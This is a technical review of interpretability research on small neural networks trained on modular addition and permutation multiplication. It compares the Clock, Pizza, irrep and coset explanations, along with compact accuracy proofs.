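McCracken and colleagues estimated how many frequencies are enough by supposing that a network draws m of them at random and gives them equal weight. The right answer then scores m. With probability at least ρ, it beats every wrong answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, a success probability of 0.9 and a margin parameter δ of 0.1, m has to exceed about 4.6, so five random frequencies should give a lead of more than 0.5 nine times out of ten. For n = 4,999 the bound is about 8.3, so nine frequencies are enough for a modulus 85 times as large. The paper presents the result as a theorem, but the derivation is heuristic because it replaces each cosine with a parabola that fits well only near the peak. The bound also applies to randomly chosen frequencies, and a lucky set can do better, as Model A's three frequencies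 did in the example.

As predicted, the measured number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, both in transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013 and in networks without attention with moduli up to 4,999. This growth supports the general view that these networks add cosines, but it is weak evidence about the Clock and the Pizza, because either method would need more frequencies for the same reason.

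Networks also tended to avoid certain combinations of frequencies. Among 100,000 networks without attention that added modulo 91, those that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to use 1 or 4 as well. McCracken and colleagues compare this to the rule that the moduli in the exact theorem must not share factors. Yet each of Model A's main circles had a partner with twice its frequency. The difference may come from the architecture, because a Pizza has a blind spot for the partner to cover, while networks that receive the embeddings side by side can avoid the blind spot.

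One-layer networks with one-hot inputs, in which each number is a list of zeros with a single 1, are a known exception to the logarithmic count. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, constructed a solution for such a network in which each neuron has one frequency and every frequency appears, which would mean 29 frequencies modulo 59. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that using every frequency gives the largest possible margin. McCracken and colleagues confirmed that these networks learn all the frequencies when trained. They also found that adding either a trainable embedding or another layer cut the number to a handful, but they don't know why.

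### Aligned and independent phases

The frequency of a simple neuron leaves open where its two waves have their peaks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe these positions by two phases, φ for the wave in a and ψ for the wave in b. A trigonometric identity shows why the phases matter:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ) = 2 cos((w(a − b) + φ − ψ)/2) × cos((w(a + b) + φ + ψ)/2)

The first cosine depends only on the difference between the inputs, and the neuron's preactivation is zero wherever that cosine is zero. When φ = ψ, this happens if the two inputs are directly opposite each other on the circle. If every neuron in a cluster has aligned phases, all of their preactivations are zero for these pairs of inputs.

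If the phases are aligned, every preactivation in the cluster is a weighted sum of two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so the input pairs fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the cluster needs four quantities, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These give the positions of a and b on their separate circles, so the input pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together projects the torus onto the disc. This projection loses information, which is why the Pizza has its blind spot.

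The phases also determine which formula the logits follow. Suppose a cluster has many neurons, with phases spread evenly round the circle and output phases equal to φ + ψ. If the phases are aligned, averaging over the neurons gives exactly the Pizza formula, including the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. If they are independent, the neurons have their blind spots at different values of a − b, so the factor averages to a constant and the result is the Clock formula. A ReLU layer can therefore produce Clock logits without attention to multiply the inputs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network built with independent phases gives the right answer with probability tending to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

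Training produces both arrangements. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes trained networks in which each neuron has a single input phase and an output phase twice as large. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), each neuron has separate weights for the two inputs. After training, the two input phases are independent, and the output phase is their sum.

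### A disc in the Clock network

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then looked for the two shapes in trained networks, including Model A and Model B, which they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. In Model B, the supposed Clock, they computed the principal components of the preactivations of the cluster with frequency 21. The first two explained more than 99 per cent of the variance and formed a disc, much like the one in Model A. The preactivations of an exact Clock would have formed a circle, because it has already added the angles by then. In a network that received the embeddings side by side, four components each explained about a quarter of the variance, as expected for a torus. The summed activity of the cluster in Model B was also highest when a and b were close together. Zhong and colleagues had treated this dependence on distance as the mark of a Pizza.

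To check that this was not limited to one network, the researchers trained 2,812 networks, 703 for each of four architectures. The main text could be read as giving 703 as the total, but according to the appendices it is the number per architecture. Two architectures were transformers, one with fixed attention and one with learned attention. The other two had no attention; one added the embeddings and the other placed them side by side. For each neuron, the researchers recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. If the phases are aligned, a = b for this pair. Neurons in the networks that add embeddings met this condition perfectly, those in the transformers clustered around it with some spread, and those in the side-by-side networks were scattered widely.

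They compared the resulting distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy between fixed and learned attention was 0.034 in the appendix (a figure caption gives 0.024), compared with 0.289 between the two architectures without attention. Every difference was statistically significant, but with 20,000 sampled points per distribution, even a trivial difference would be significant.

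For deeper networks, the researchers used Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids. These numbers are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. They trained 100 networks of each architecture with one, two and three layers. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the networks that add embeddings mostly had discs, while the networks that place embeddings side by side had tori. In later layers, the discs became circles, a little sooner with learned attention than with fixed attention, and the tori turned directly into circles. The method has trouble detecting small holes, so it could mistake a very flat torus for a disc. The researchers think this limitation also explains why discs sometimes appeared even in the logits.

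*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, gives a more conciliatory version of the conclusion. It reports that both kinds of transformer contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and the logits. On this view, Zhong and colleagues gave separate names to two stages of one computation.

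### What the older measures still separate

The same team recomputed gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, using every combination of inputs and answer instead of a random sample. The two architectures without attention lay near opposite extremes on both measures, and the transformers fell between them and overlapped with one another. Neither measure was always enough to tell which kind of attention a network had. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the measures detect only whether the two phases of a neuron differ.

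Their appendix gives the distances between the architectures on each measure. The figures can be compared only within a column, and only roughly, because the researchers adjusted the scale for each comparison.

| Architectures compared | Neurons' peak inputs | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Added embeddings and fixed attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
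| Added embeddings and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Side by side and fixed attention | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Side by side and learned attention | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Added embeddings and side by side | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The two kinds of transformer are the closest pair in every column, but on gradient symmetricity the gap between them is more than half as large as the gap between the extremes. The appendix describes this gap as a "very strong difference" in the table but as small in the text, and the table's description is better. Gradient symmetricity separates most, but not all, networks with learned attention from those with fixed attention.

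The paper's main text also describes the networks that simply add the embeddings as nearly the same as both kinds of transformer. Yet both older measures place the transformers far from these networks, and the appendix infers that the transformers "are not performing vector addition". The distance is large partly because the phases in the adding networks align perfectly, so even a slight spread in the transformers makes the distributions easy to tell apart. But by the paper's own theorem, the shape is an exact disc only if the phases align perfectly, and any spread makes it a torus, however flat.

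### Networks that do not fit the simple model

The unifying account concerns neurons rather than embeddings, so it can cover some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside for their non-circular embeddings. An embedding may mix several frequencies while each neuron responds to one of them. McCracken and colleagues report that single waves fitted the great majority of first-layer neurons, and that the fit improved as networks became wider. The exceptions combine several multiples of one frequency, or occasionally have half a frequency. In the network where they tested this, removing a whole cluster of mixed neurons barely changed accuracy.

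The later phase measurements cannot test this model a second time, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assumed that the neurons were simple when estimating their phases. They did so because direct fits to the activations were too noisy. Their results therefore apply to networks with non-circular embeddings only if the neurons in those networks are also simple.

Square waves, which jump between two values, can also work in place of pure waves. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) constructs idealised ReLU networks from square waves as well as from cosines, and all of them almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows. The idea of approximate cosets would still apply, because a square wave, though not a simple neuron, is high on one run of numbers in the remapped order and low on the rest.

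### Whether the abstraction could fail

That flexibility is also a weakness. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons activate on approximate cosets, but an approximate coset can be a run of any length, and any single wave is positive on a run of numbers in its remapped order. They acknowledge in their appendix that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. The theorem therefore provides terms for describing the finding that neurons learn waves, and the evidence for the account comes from that finding.

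*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves that any two networks computing the same function share an interpretation if the level of abstraction can be chosen freely. All networks with perfect accuracy on modular addition would then count as using the same algorithm. A claim of universality is therefore non-trivial only if researchers fix the level beforehand and some correct network could fail to match it.

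The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem narrowly passes this test. A network that had memorised all 3,481 answers, or one that added digits and carried, would not fit the theorem's template. The one-layer networks with one-hot inputs do not fit it in practice either, since they use every frequency and the template specifies a logarithmic number. But the template leaves out how a network combines a and b at a given frequency, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues allow for this when they write that quite different Pizza and Clock circuits can compute the features. Merge sort and quicksort both split a list, sort the parts and put them together, but programmers still call them different algorithms, partly because they slow down on different inputs.

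Research from 2026 has mostly built on the unified account without debating it. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* uses the map from torus to circle to predict which small changes to the embeddings will make a network fail. The most damaging changes were concentrated at the frequencies the network used, and an attack designed for one network worked on another to the extent that they shared frequencies. This shows that the waves matter to the computation, but the same result would be expected under either the Clock or the Pizza. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), on multiplication, cites the Clock and the Pizza as proof that a task can have several algorithmic solutions, and soon after credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying them. No one seems to have answered the unifying argument directly.

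### The case for two algorithms

The strongest evidence for a real difference comes from Model B. When Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, its accuracy did not depend on a − b. If Model B used only the disc, it should have been less accurate on numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle, as Model A was. It probably uses something outside the disc for those answers.

The principal components do not rule this out. In the cluster that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined, up to 1 per cent of the variance lies outside the disc. Even that small share could matter, because the main signal almost vanishes near the centre of the disc, where a small additional signal could decide the answer. Attention could supply this signal, because weights close to one half give the midpoint plus a small correction, which contains the products that the Clock requires. Moisescu-Pareja and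 colleagues found some first-layer neurons in transformers with learned attention that respond partly to a + b itself, and they describe attention as a weak non-linearity. The signal could also bypass the ReLU layer through the residual stream.

Their results do rule out the textbook Clock as a description of Model B's first layer, and they make it hard to argue that the two kinds of transformer learn entirely separate circuits. The networks look more like members of one family that differ in their phases, which range from fully aligned to independent, and in how much attention contributes. Whether Model B and Model A run the same algorithm depends on how much Model B relies on its small departures from the disc. An ablation could measure this by leaving Model B with a single circle, deleting everything in the preactivations outside the disc, and blocking the direct path from attention to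 the logits. If accuracy then collapsed for nearly opposite numbers but held up for the rest, Model B would have been relying on a step that the Pizza does not have.

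## Multiplying permutations: two explanations of the same networks

The networks behind the Clock and the Pizza differ in design, so it is unsurprising that their mechanisms differ. But two teams trained networks of the same design to multiply permutations and still reached different conclusions about how they work. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks turn permutations into matrices and multiply the matrices. A year later, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the networks work out which cosets contain the product. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for parity.

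Both teams mainly studied multiplication in S<sub>5</sub>, whose 120 permutations give 14,400 possible input pairs. The network has no attention. It looks up a separate embedding for each of its inputs, x and y, and passes both to 128 ReLU neurons, whose outputs determine a logit for each possible answer z. The steps before the ReLU involve only weighted sums, so each neuron receives the sum of a number that depends on x and a number that depends on y. The teams disagree about what these numbers represent.

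### Permutations as matrices

If the items A, B and C sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each of the six rearrangements in S<sub>3</sub> is a symmetry of the triangle: leaving it alone, turning it by 120° or 240°, or reflecting it in one of three lines. Each movement has its own 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined movement. A set of matrices that copies a group's multiplication in this way is a representation of the group.

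The triangle's representation is irreducible (an irrep) because no line through the centre stays in place under all six movements. Each rearrangement also corresponds to a 3 × 3 matrix that shuffles a list of three numbers. These matrices all leave the list (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so they split into the triangle's irrep and the trivial irrep, which assigns 1 to every permutation. The remaining irrep of S<sub>3</sub> is the sign, which assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones.

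The trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its main diagonal. For the three irreps of S<sub>3</sub>, the traces are:

| Permutations | Symmetry of the triangle | Trivial | Sign | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave every item in place | None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Move all three items | Turn by 120° or 240° | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Swap two items | Reflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |

S<sub>5</sub> has seven irreps, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The standard irrep is the counterpart of the triangle. It places the five items at the corners of a four-dimensional figure, all equally far apart. Its trace, like the triangle's, is the number of items the permutation leaves in place minus one.

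### Composition by representations

The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed works for any finite group. The network looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) of some irrep ρ and multiplies them, which gives ρ(xy). It then multiplies the result by the matrix of each possible answer's inverse and takes the trace:

logit for z = tr(ρ(x) ρ(y) ρ(z⁻¹)) = tr ρ(xyz⁻¹)

If z is the right answer, xyz⁻¹ is the identity, and no other matrix in the irrep has as large a trace as the identity matrix. In S<sub>3</sub>, the score from the triangle is 2 for the right answer, −1 for the two wrong answers of the same parity, and 0 for the three of the opposite parity. In S<sub>5</sub>, the score from the standard irrep is the number of places in which z agrees with xy, minus one. The sign cannot solve the task alone, since all 60 answers of the right parity get the same score. For modular addition, the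 matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

The researchers supported this account with four kinds of evidence from one network trained on S<sub>5</sub>:

- The logits correlated with the traces of only two irreps, the sign (0.51) and the standard irrep (0.77), which together explained 85 per cent of their variation.
- The embeddings could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard irrep's 4 × 4 matrices.
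- The researchers could reconstruct the matrices ρ(xy) almost exactly from the neurons' outputs.
- Removing the standard irrep of xy from those outputs raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 120 answers (4.79). Removing what depended on x or y alone changed nothing.

The multiplication step had the weakest support. In the neurons for the standard irrep, about 77 per cent of the variation came from x or y alone and only 11 per cent from ρ(xy). The sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers, was the only one for which Chughtai and colleagues worked out in detail how ReLUs multiply. They expected larger matrices to work similarly.

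### Which irreps the networks learned

They then trained this architecture and a one-layer transformer on seven groups, with four seeds each. The groups were addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, S<sub>5</sub>, S<sub>6</sub>, and the even permutations of five items (A<sub>5</sub>). For every group and architecture, the irreps in the logits explained, on average, at least 93 per cent of the variation in the embeddings and output weights.

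The choice of irreps was much less predictable. Over 50 seeds on S<sub>5</sub>, most networks used two irreps, though some used more. The sign and the standard irrep were the most common, three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Matrix size alone doesn't explain these frequencies, because the standard irrep appeared more often than the other four-dimensional one (the standard irrep multiplied by the sign), even though the latter performs better for the same total size of weights. Transformers consistently used fewer irreps than the networks without attention, despite having more parameters.

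These results are why Chughtai and colleagues favoured weak over strong universality. Every network used irreps from the same short list, but networks trained the same way did not all use the same ones. The one network the researchers analysed in detail contained only two of the six non-trivial irreps, so studying it alone would have missed the others. This finding does not depend on how the neurons combine the inputs, which is the part that Stander and colleagues disputed.

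### A neuron for parity

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S<sub>5</sub> and 100 on S<sub>6</sub>. Each had at least two neurons devoted to parity. A typical sign neuron receives 1 from an even x and −1 from an odd x, and the reverse from y. The table shows all four cases for this neuron and for a partner neuron with the opposite signs.

| x | y | Product | Sum of inputs | Neuron's output | Partner's output |
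|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Even | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even | Odd | Odd | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Odd | Even | Odd | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The product is always odd when the neuron is active, but it is even in only two out of three cases when the neuron is inactive. Adding the partner neuron's output removes the ambiguity, because the two outputs sum to 2 for odd products and 0 for even ones.

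Parity is unusually easy because the parities of x and y determine the parity of xy. A<sub>5</sub> is the only nontrivial proper subgroup of S<sub>5</sub> whose cosets multiply in this way, so the networks need another method for the rest of the task.

### A neuron for one item in one place

The product xy rearranges the row ABCDE by y first and then by x. The result begins with E exactly when y puts E in the place whose letter x then moves to the front.

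Each fact corresponds to a set of cosets. Let H<sub>1</sub> be the subgroup of the 24 permutations that leave A in first place, and H<sub>5</sub> the subgroup that leaves E in fifth place. Order matters when multiplying in S<sub>5</sub>, so a subgroup has both left and right cosets, depending on which side it is multiplied from. The right cosets of H<sub>1</sub> sort permutations by which place the first item came from, and the left cosets of H<sub>5</sub> sort them by where they put E. The two subgroups share one coset, which contains the 24 permutations that put E first.

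Stander and colleagues describe a neuron for the pair (H<sub>1</sub>, H<sub>5</sub>) with these inputs:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from x, if it fills the front from this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Input from y, if it puts E in this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose y turns ABCDE into AECDB. This puts E in second place, and y contributes −2. If x moves the letter in second place to the front, it contributes 2, the inputs cancel, and the product begins with E. If x leaves the first letter in place, it contributes 4, and the neuron's output of 2 rules out E as the first letter. Of the 25 combinations, five cancel, ten give a positive sum and ten give a negative one. The ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros, so here too an output of zero can mean either a cancellation or a negative sum, and the network needs other neurons to recover the lost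 information.

There are 25 such pairs, one for each item and place, and together they identify every permutation. Other subgroups can also be used for this. Every network had at least a few neurons for subgroups that fix one item, but many used a mixture of subgroups, sometimes with only one or two neurons for a given subgroup.

### Finding coset neurons

The researchers noticed the pattern in a histogram. One neuron's input took almost the same value throughout each coset of F<sub>20</sub>, a subgroup with 20 members. To search for the pattern systematically, they defined a measure of coset concentration for a subgroup H and a function f on the group, such as a neuron's input from x:

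C<sub>H</sub>(f) = (sum of the variances of f within each coset of H) / (variance of f over the whole group)

A score of zero means f is constant on every coset. Because the measure adds the variances instead of averaging them, a function unrelated to F<sub>20</sub> would score nearly 6 on its six cosets. The neuron in the histogram scored 2.96 after 100,000 training steps and less than 0.00001 after 130,000. S<sub>5</sub> has 156 subgroups and S<sub>6</sub> has 1,455, few enough for a computer to try them all. More than 99.2 per cent of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those scored below one millionth.

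Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S<sub>5</sub> and reduced it to 99 and 98 per cent in the other two. With a threshold of 0.00001, the median network lost 24 of its 128 neurons and still had perfect accuracy. The coset neurons are therefore enough to do the task. But the ablation does not show how they do it, because a neuron that helped to multiply matrices could also be constant on cosets.

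### Interventions that fit several mechanisms

Stander and colleagues then altered the networks to test the proposed circuit. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, later made the same changes to 128 networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so these networks cannot be using exact cosets. The last two columns show what each account of S<sub>5</sub> implies.

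| Alteration | Accuracy on S<sub>5</sub> | Accuracy modulo 53 | Cosets | Matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% | – | – |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% | Failure | Failure |
| Flip the sign of one input | 0% | 0% | Failure | Failure |
| Flip the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% | No change | No change |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100%, lower loss | 99.88%, lower loss | Lower loss | No prediction |

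Swapping the embeddings feeds each one into connections trained for the other, which should harm almost any network of this design. Flipping the sign of one embedding breaks the cancellation in a coset neuron, but it would also turn ρ(x)ρ(y) into −ρ(xy) and give the right answer the lowest logit. Flipping both signs restores the matrix product, and it leaves the coset circuit intact because inputs that cancelled before still cancel.

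Only replacing ReLU with the absolute value seemed to favour the coset explanation. With the absolute value, a single neuron is enough to show whether the product lies in the shared coset, because its output is zero if it does and positive otherwise. The loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, and Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix-multiplication explanation gives no reason to expect this drop. Wu and colleagues offer a more general reason for it. ReLU(u) equals (u + |u|)/2, and in the circuit they describe, the u/2 parts cancel when the neurons are summed, so the replacement doubles the logits. In a network that is already accurate, this roughly squares so small a loss, which would by itself reduce it to about 4 × 10⁻¹².

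Stander and colleagues also added random noise to the neurons' inputs. Noise that raised the inputs on average reduced accuracy to 88 per cent, while noise that lowered them reduced it only to 98 per cent, as one would expect if zero is the threshold for coset membership. The networks that add modulo 53 showed the same asymmetry (50 and 83 per cent). The results of all these interventions are consistent with the coset account, but a network that could not be using cosets would have given similar results.

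### The same evidence under both accounts

Most of the evidence that the networks multiply matrices also fits the coset explanation. A network with neurons for each pair of item and place in effect counts the statements, such as "E comes first", that are true of both xy and z. This count is the number of places where xy and z agree, which is one more than the standard irrep's trace, so both explanations lead to the same pattern in the logits.

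The 17 directions in the embeddings have a similar explanation. The statement "E comes first" corresponds to an entry of a 5 × 5 permutation matrix that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Once their average is subtracted, functions built from such statements use only the 16 directions of the standard irrep. Except for the sign, Stander and colleagues found no table of matrices in the embeddings, but coset neurons would produce the concentration on irreps that Chughtai and colleagues had measured.

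Reconstructing ρ(xy) from the neurons, like a successful probe, shows only that the information is present. It doesn't show that the network multiplied matrices to get it, because neurons that detect where the product puts each item would supply the same information. For the same reason, removing ρ(xy) would disable a coset circuit too.

Some findings favour the coset explanation. The matrix account does not explain why a neuron's inputs take only a few distinct values. Neurons for the same coset had similar effects on the logits, with an average correlation of 0.81, but the correlation was about zero for neurons whose subgroups differed only in which items they fix. Many of these uncorrelated neurons shared an irrep, so irreps alone do not explain how the network groups its neurons. Chughtai and colleagues had themselves seen embeddings cluster into cosets in a two-dimensional plot, but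 they were unsure whether the clusters meant anything.

The coset account also doesn't fully explain the neurons for D<sub>10</sub>, the symmetries of a pentagon. Marking membership of this subgroup uses both five-dimensional irreps equally, yet each trained circuit used only one, and which one varied between runs. The two versions behave identically but would be different circuits under the matrix account. The coset account treats them as the same circuit but doesn't explain why the network leaves out the other irrep. Stander and colleagues suspected that training favours wide margins between right and wrong answers, but did not show it.

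### Vectors that an irrep permutes

Wu and colleagues trained another 100 networks on S<sub>5</sub> and found that every neuron in them used a single irrep and was constant on cosets. The two teams had therefore described different properties of the same neurons. Wu and colleagues connect the two accounts through what they call a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute. The corners of the triangle are a ρ-set for S<sub>3</sub>, since every symmetry moves corners to corners. The researchers extracted the corners of a tetrahedron from the weights of networks trained on S<sub>4</sub>, and the corners of an icosahedron from those trained on A<sub>5</sub>.

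The permutations that leave one of these vectors in place form a subgroup, and those that move it to a given position form a coset. A neuron that measures the vector's position along a fixed direction is therefore constant on each coset, and it uses only one irrep. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any function with both properties comes from a ρ-set in this way.

Their circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors b and b′ in the ρ-set B, and all the neurons share one fixed vector a:

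logit for z = −Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′), summed over all b and b′ in B

For the standard irrep of S<sub>5</sub>, B contains the five corners, and the circuit has 25 neurons, one for each pairing of an item with a place. Multiplying a by the five corners gives five numbers, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 of the (H<sub>1</sub>, H<sub>5</sub>) neuron. Because a is the same throughout the circuit, all 25 neurons use the same five numbers.

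That requirement makes the circuit work. Each neuron corresponds to one item in one place. When active, it lowers the logits of answers that put that item there, relative to the other answers. Each answer places five items, so five neurons can lower its logit. For the right answer, the inputs to each of these neurons cancel. For a wrong answer, the five net inputs are the differences between two orderings of the same five numbers. These differences add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive and the answer's logit falls. With the numbers above and corners at distance 1 from the centre, the right answer always scores 10 and the best wrong answer 7.5. The 25 neurons compensate for one another when some are inactive, so they don't need separate partner neurons.

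The size of the ρ-sets also helps explain which irreps networks tend to learn. A complete circuit needs as many neurons as the square of the number of vectors in its ρ-set, except for the sign irrep, which needs only two.

| Irrep of S<sub>5</sub> | Size of its matrices | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 |
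| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues point out that this order matches how often the irreps appeared across the 50 seeds, although Chughtai and colleagues described the middle three as about equally common. Only the six-dimensional irrep, which never appeared, would need more than the network's 128 neurons.

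### Symmetry in both inputs

Since ρ(x) and ρ(y) only reorder the vectors in B, applying them to every vector leaves the sum as a whole unchanged. The formula therefore simplifies to

logit for z = −Σ (b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′) × ReLU(a · (b − b′))

The inputs no longer appear in the ReLU, and the logit depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. This is the identity when z = xy, and otherwise it describes how z differs from the correct answer. The corresponding quantity in addition is c − a − b. If g multiplies x from the left and h multiplies y from the right, the correct answer changes from xy to gxyh, and the logit for each z becomes the logit for gzh. Wu and colleagues call this bi-equivariance, or equivariance in both inputs. It makes all 14,400 input pairs equivalent, so the correct answer's logit exceeds the others by the same margin for every pair.

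Every correct network must have part of this symmetry, because its highest logit must move from xy to gxyh, but the other logits need not move the same way. The Clock's logits have the full symmetry, while the Pizza's do not because they shrink when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle.

The earlier accounts missed the symmetry for different reasons. The trace formula has this symmetry, since cyclically reordering the factors does not change a trace. But Chughtai and colleagues treated the ReLU step as a black box for every irrep except the sign, so they could not show how real neurons would produce it. Stander and colleagues specified when a neuron's inputs cancel, but not how strongly it responds otherwise or whether different neurons use matching numbers. If each neuron had its own five numbers, all of them could still be constant on cosets and cancel at the right times. But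 the differences for a wrong answer would no longer have to add up to zero, and the answer might lose no points.

Training does not always produce a shared vector a. When Wu and colleagues tried to derive guaranteed accuracy bounds from the combined account, they found that it held for only 55 of the 100 networks. In the others, the vector a varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. Networks with a varying a tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that their solution was poorer. The account failed for 78 per cent of networks trained on A<sub>5</sub>, mostly because of missing pairs. The researchers suspect that such networks approximate the full sum, much as networks that add modulo a prime approximate an integral.

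### Dihedral groups and later theory

Dihedral groups, which consist of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, lie between addition and general permutations. Rotations add like numbers on a clock, but once reflections are included, the order of multiplication matters. *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, by McCracken, Wei and colleagues, reports some neurons that concentrate on exact cosets and others that concentrate on approximate cosets, as in modular addition. A fuller study, *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication*, finds the same algorithm in transformers and networks without attention. Each cluster of neurons narrows the answer down to a class of group members, and the logits combine the clusters, whose number grows only logarithmically.

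Similar results exist for groups whose elements are lists of numbers, added entry by entry modulo a prime. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues (2026) describe the algorithm learned for these groups as a multidimensional Chinese Remainder Theorem. The dihedral study conjectures that networks divide and conquer every group multiplication task.

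Mathematical work has made more progress on irreps than on cosets. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* shows that, for any finite group, training almost surely drives each neuron to a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, where the two differ). The neuron's weights also take the form that Wu and colleagues had observed, in which one pair of vectors describes each set of weights and the output weights match the product of the input weights. The proof covers networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU and that train on every question, so it does not address unseen ones. For groups in which order doesn't matter, it also shows that the seed influences which irrep a neuron learns, which is almost surely the one that is strongest in the neuron at the start.

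Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues proved in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) that two-layer networks with very small starting weights learn one irrep at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group. Neither result shows that the vectors of different neurons form a complete ρ-set, the condition that failed in many of the networks Wu and colleagues trained.

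## Measuring how far a network is from its explanation

Wu and colleagues discovered that their combined account fails for many permutation networks when they tried to write compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. Running a small network on every input gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy with less computation, but it needs an explanation of the network. For example, if the explanation implies that many inputs are equivalent, checking one of them covers the rest. Since a trained network never matches its idealised circuit exactly, the proof must also allow for the difference, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. The guarantee therefore measures how closely the network follows the explanation.

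### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a simple task called max-of-K, in which a network receives K numbers and has to output the largest. In the main experiments, the network was a transformer with a single attention head and no ReLU layer, and it received four numbers from 0 to 63. They trained it from 151 different seeds, and the trained networks averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy.

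In all of these networks, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight, relative to the others, by about 3.4, so in the sequence 50, 7, 12, 30 almost all the attention goes to 50. The order of the numbers is irrelevant to the task, and the networks are nearly invariant to it. Blanking the part of the attention scores that depends on position barely changed accuracy.

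There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. The first shortcut works because attention produces a weighted average. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network is right on certain simpler sequences, such as 50, 7, 7, 30 and 50, 12, 12, 30, it must also be right on 50, 7, 12, 30. The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, and it assumes the least favourable order for each. Another shortcut groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes each behaves as badly as the worst of them.

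| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first shortcut cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. The second saves much less computation and loses 25 points.

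Gross and colleagues describe such a proof as a "pessimal ablation". It has to assign the most harmful values, rather than zeros or averages, to the parts that an explanation leaves out, because otherwise its conclusion might not hold for every input.

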